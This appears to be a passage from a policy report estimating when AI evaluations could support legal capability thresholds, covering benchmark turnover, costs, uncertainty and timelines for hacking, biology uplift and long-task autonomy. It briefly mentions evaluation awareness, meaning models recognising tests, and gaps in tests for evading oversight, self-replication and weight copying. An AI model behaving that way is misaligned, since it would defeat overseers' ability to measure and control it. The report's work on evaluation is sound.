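Saturation matters less for a legal threshold than for a leaderboard. A breath analyser that can't read above 2 mg/L still works for enforcing a limit of 0.35 mg/L. A test on which the top five models all score 97% can't rank them, but it can show that all five exceed a threshold of 50%. It stops being useful if the questions leak, or if the legislature wanted to single out exceptional models and every new model now exceeds the threshold. A committee that had chosen 50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 would have seen a model pass it within six months, when even the accelerated track had at least a year and a half left to run.

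A standard tied to one benchmark would therefore probably be obsolete on publication. A workable standard would have to govern how tests are built and replaced. It could define the population of tasks, how to draw a new batch, how many independent experts must solve each task, and what evidence requires an authority to retire a batch. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the rules for revising and retiring a benchmark when it is designed.

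The threshold would then have to carry over from one batch to the next. If a group of frozen models averaged 50% on the old batch and 44% on the new one, a threshold of 50% would become about 44%, with some added uncertainty. A committee could write the conversion rule once and leave the batches to a custodian.

### Reasons to expect faster or slower progress

More money would help, because little has been spent so far. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a single AAL-3 audit could cost about as much per year as Britain is spending on its whole measurement centre. They expect automation to reduce audit costs, although auditors may then spend the savings on more computing.

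AI could also speed up the writing of tests. Models can already draft tasks, attempt them in several ways and look for grading errors, which would leave experts to check the results. Hacking tests have a steady supply of new material because people keep finding flaws in software. OpenAI built its fresh test for Astra from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Twenty tasks are too few for a legal test, because a score of 50% would have a standard uncertainty of 11 percentage points from the choice of tasks alone.

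Legal demand may be the strongest reason for optimism. Developers have little commercial reason to find out how closely two laboratories' results agree, but they would have one if a release depended on it. However, some stages, such as a two-year trial, can't be shortened by spending more.

The main reason to expect slower progress is that models are taking on longer tasks, which cost more to run. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) analysed data in which the cost of running an AI model on a task roughly doubled when the time a person needs for the task doubled. Bova assumes that the length of task models can handle doubles every seven months. Over three years, that would multiply the cost of an attempt at the longest tasks by about 35. If a committee took three years to finish its work, an attempt that cost $200 at the start would cost about $7,000 by the end, unless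 computing became cheaper.

Bova then simulated what happens up to 2030 if testers can't afford the full range of tasks and drop the hardest ones. Testers who used a weighted benchmark score noticed late, and sometimes never, that a model had crossed a threshold. When they instead fitted a curve to the results, as METR does for its time horizons, the delay disappeared. But Bova generated the simulated results from the same kind of curve, which gives the method an advantage it may not have with real models.

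Evaluation awareness could cancel some of the progress, since even a carefully built test can give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. Thresholds that put the burden of proof on developers would need tests that can rule one out.

### Estimates for three kinds of capability

The dates in the table are inferences from these timetables, on the assumption that work on a specific test begins in 2027. Nobody has published them as forecasts. A test "supports" a threshold here if its uncertainty is known, results from several laboratories agree within that uncertainty, and there is some evidence that higher scores go with greater danger.

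| Capability | Earliest plausible date | More likely |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, checkable skills, such as exploiting a specified class of software flaw | 2029 | 2030 to 2032 |
| Human uplift in biology | 2031 | Mid-2030s |
| Autonomy over long tasks | 2032 | After 2035, and perhaps never as a single score |

Tests of narrow skills could support fixed thresholds first, because a program can check the answers. An authority could write the procedure and build the tasks in 2027, have laboratories compare results on frozen models in 2028, and then run a two-year trial, which would allow a threshold in early 2031. Skipping the trial would allow a threshold in 2029, but the authority would know much less about whether the scores are related to real attacks. Sending the procedure through an international committee first would add a year or two.

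Biology is harder because the measurement involves people. The earlier example needed about 530 novices in each group to bring the expanded uncertainty down to 5 points. Ten laboratories, each supervising 20 novices at a time for eight weeks, would need six rounds, or about 11 months. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

The rules for such trials are also new. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) presents its advice as a starting point that would ideally develop as the TOP guidelines on open research practices did. A committee proposed those in 2015, and a substantially updated version followed in 2025. At the same pace, a comparable update to the trial guidelines would appear in 2036. The process could be shorter if a few large trials showed that a cheap benchmark predicts uplift well, because the threshold could then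 refer to the benchmark.

Autonomy is the hardest of the three to measure. If a model's time horizon is 16 hours now, the most that METR includes in its trend line, and horizons double every seven months, its successors in four years will have a horizon of about 1,850 hours, or roughly a working year. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks of that length would take 111,000 hours of skilled work. At $100 an hour, this would cost about $11 million, and the results would arrive a year after the people started.

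There are also few tests for the abilities that worry people most. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions in which none covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. This slightly overstates the gap, since the UK AI Security Institute published a set of self-replication tasks in 2025. But a legislature that wanted a threshold for autonomy would still have few tests to build on. It might do better to set thresholds for some component skills, such as copying a model's weights to another server, which are narrow enough to check.

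### Milestones

Several events would be good reasons to change these estimates.

| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, three independent laboratories run the same frozen model blind on one hacking test and agree, each with an expanded uncertainty of 5 points or less | Makes 2029 or 2030 realistic for narrow skills |
| Nobody has published such a comparison by the end of 2028 | Moves narrow skills to the mid-2030s |
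| A metrology institute supplies a frozen model with a certified score | Brings narrow skills forward by about a year |
| A standards committee starts work on one specific test, with a permissible error | Suggests a finished procedure two or three years later |
| A custodian replaces a test and publishes the conversion between old and new scores, with its uncertainty | Weakens the objection that tests expire too quickly for the law |
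| Trials with several models show that a benchmark predicts how much novices gain | Brings biology forward by several years |
| Researchers find a measure of difficulty for very long tasks that doesn't require timing people | Brings autonomy forward by several years |
| A model that tested well under a threshold turns out to have been far over it | Pushes back every estimate |

The blind comparison would be the most informative of these for the effort involved, because it needs no new law or standard. If nobody has done it by the end of 2028, it will most likely be because no institution made it a priority.
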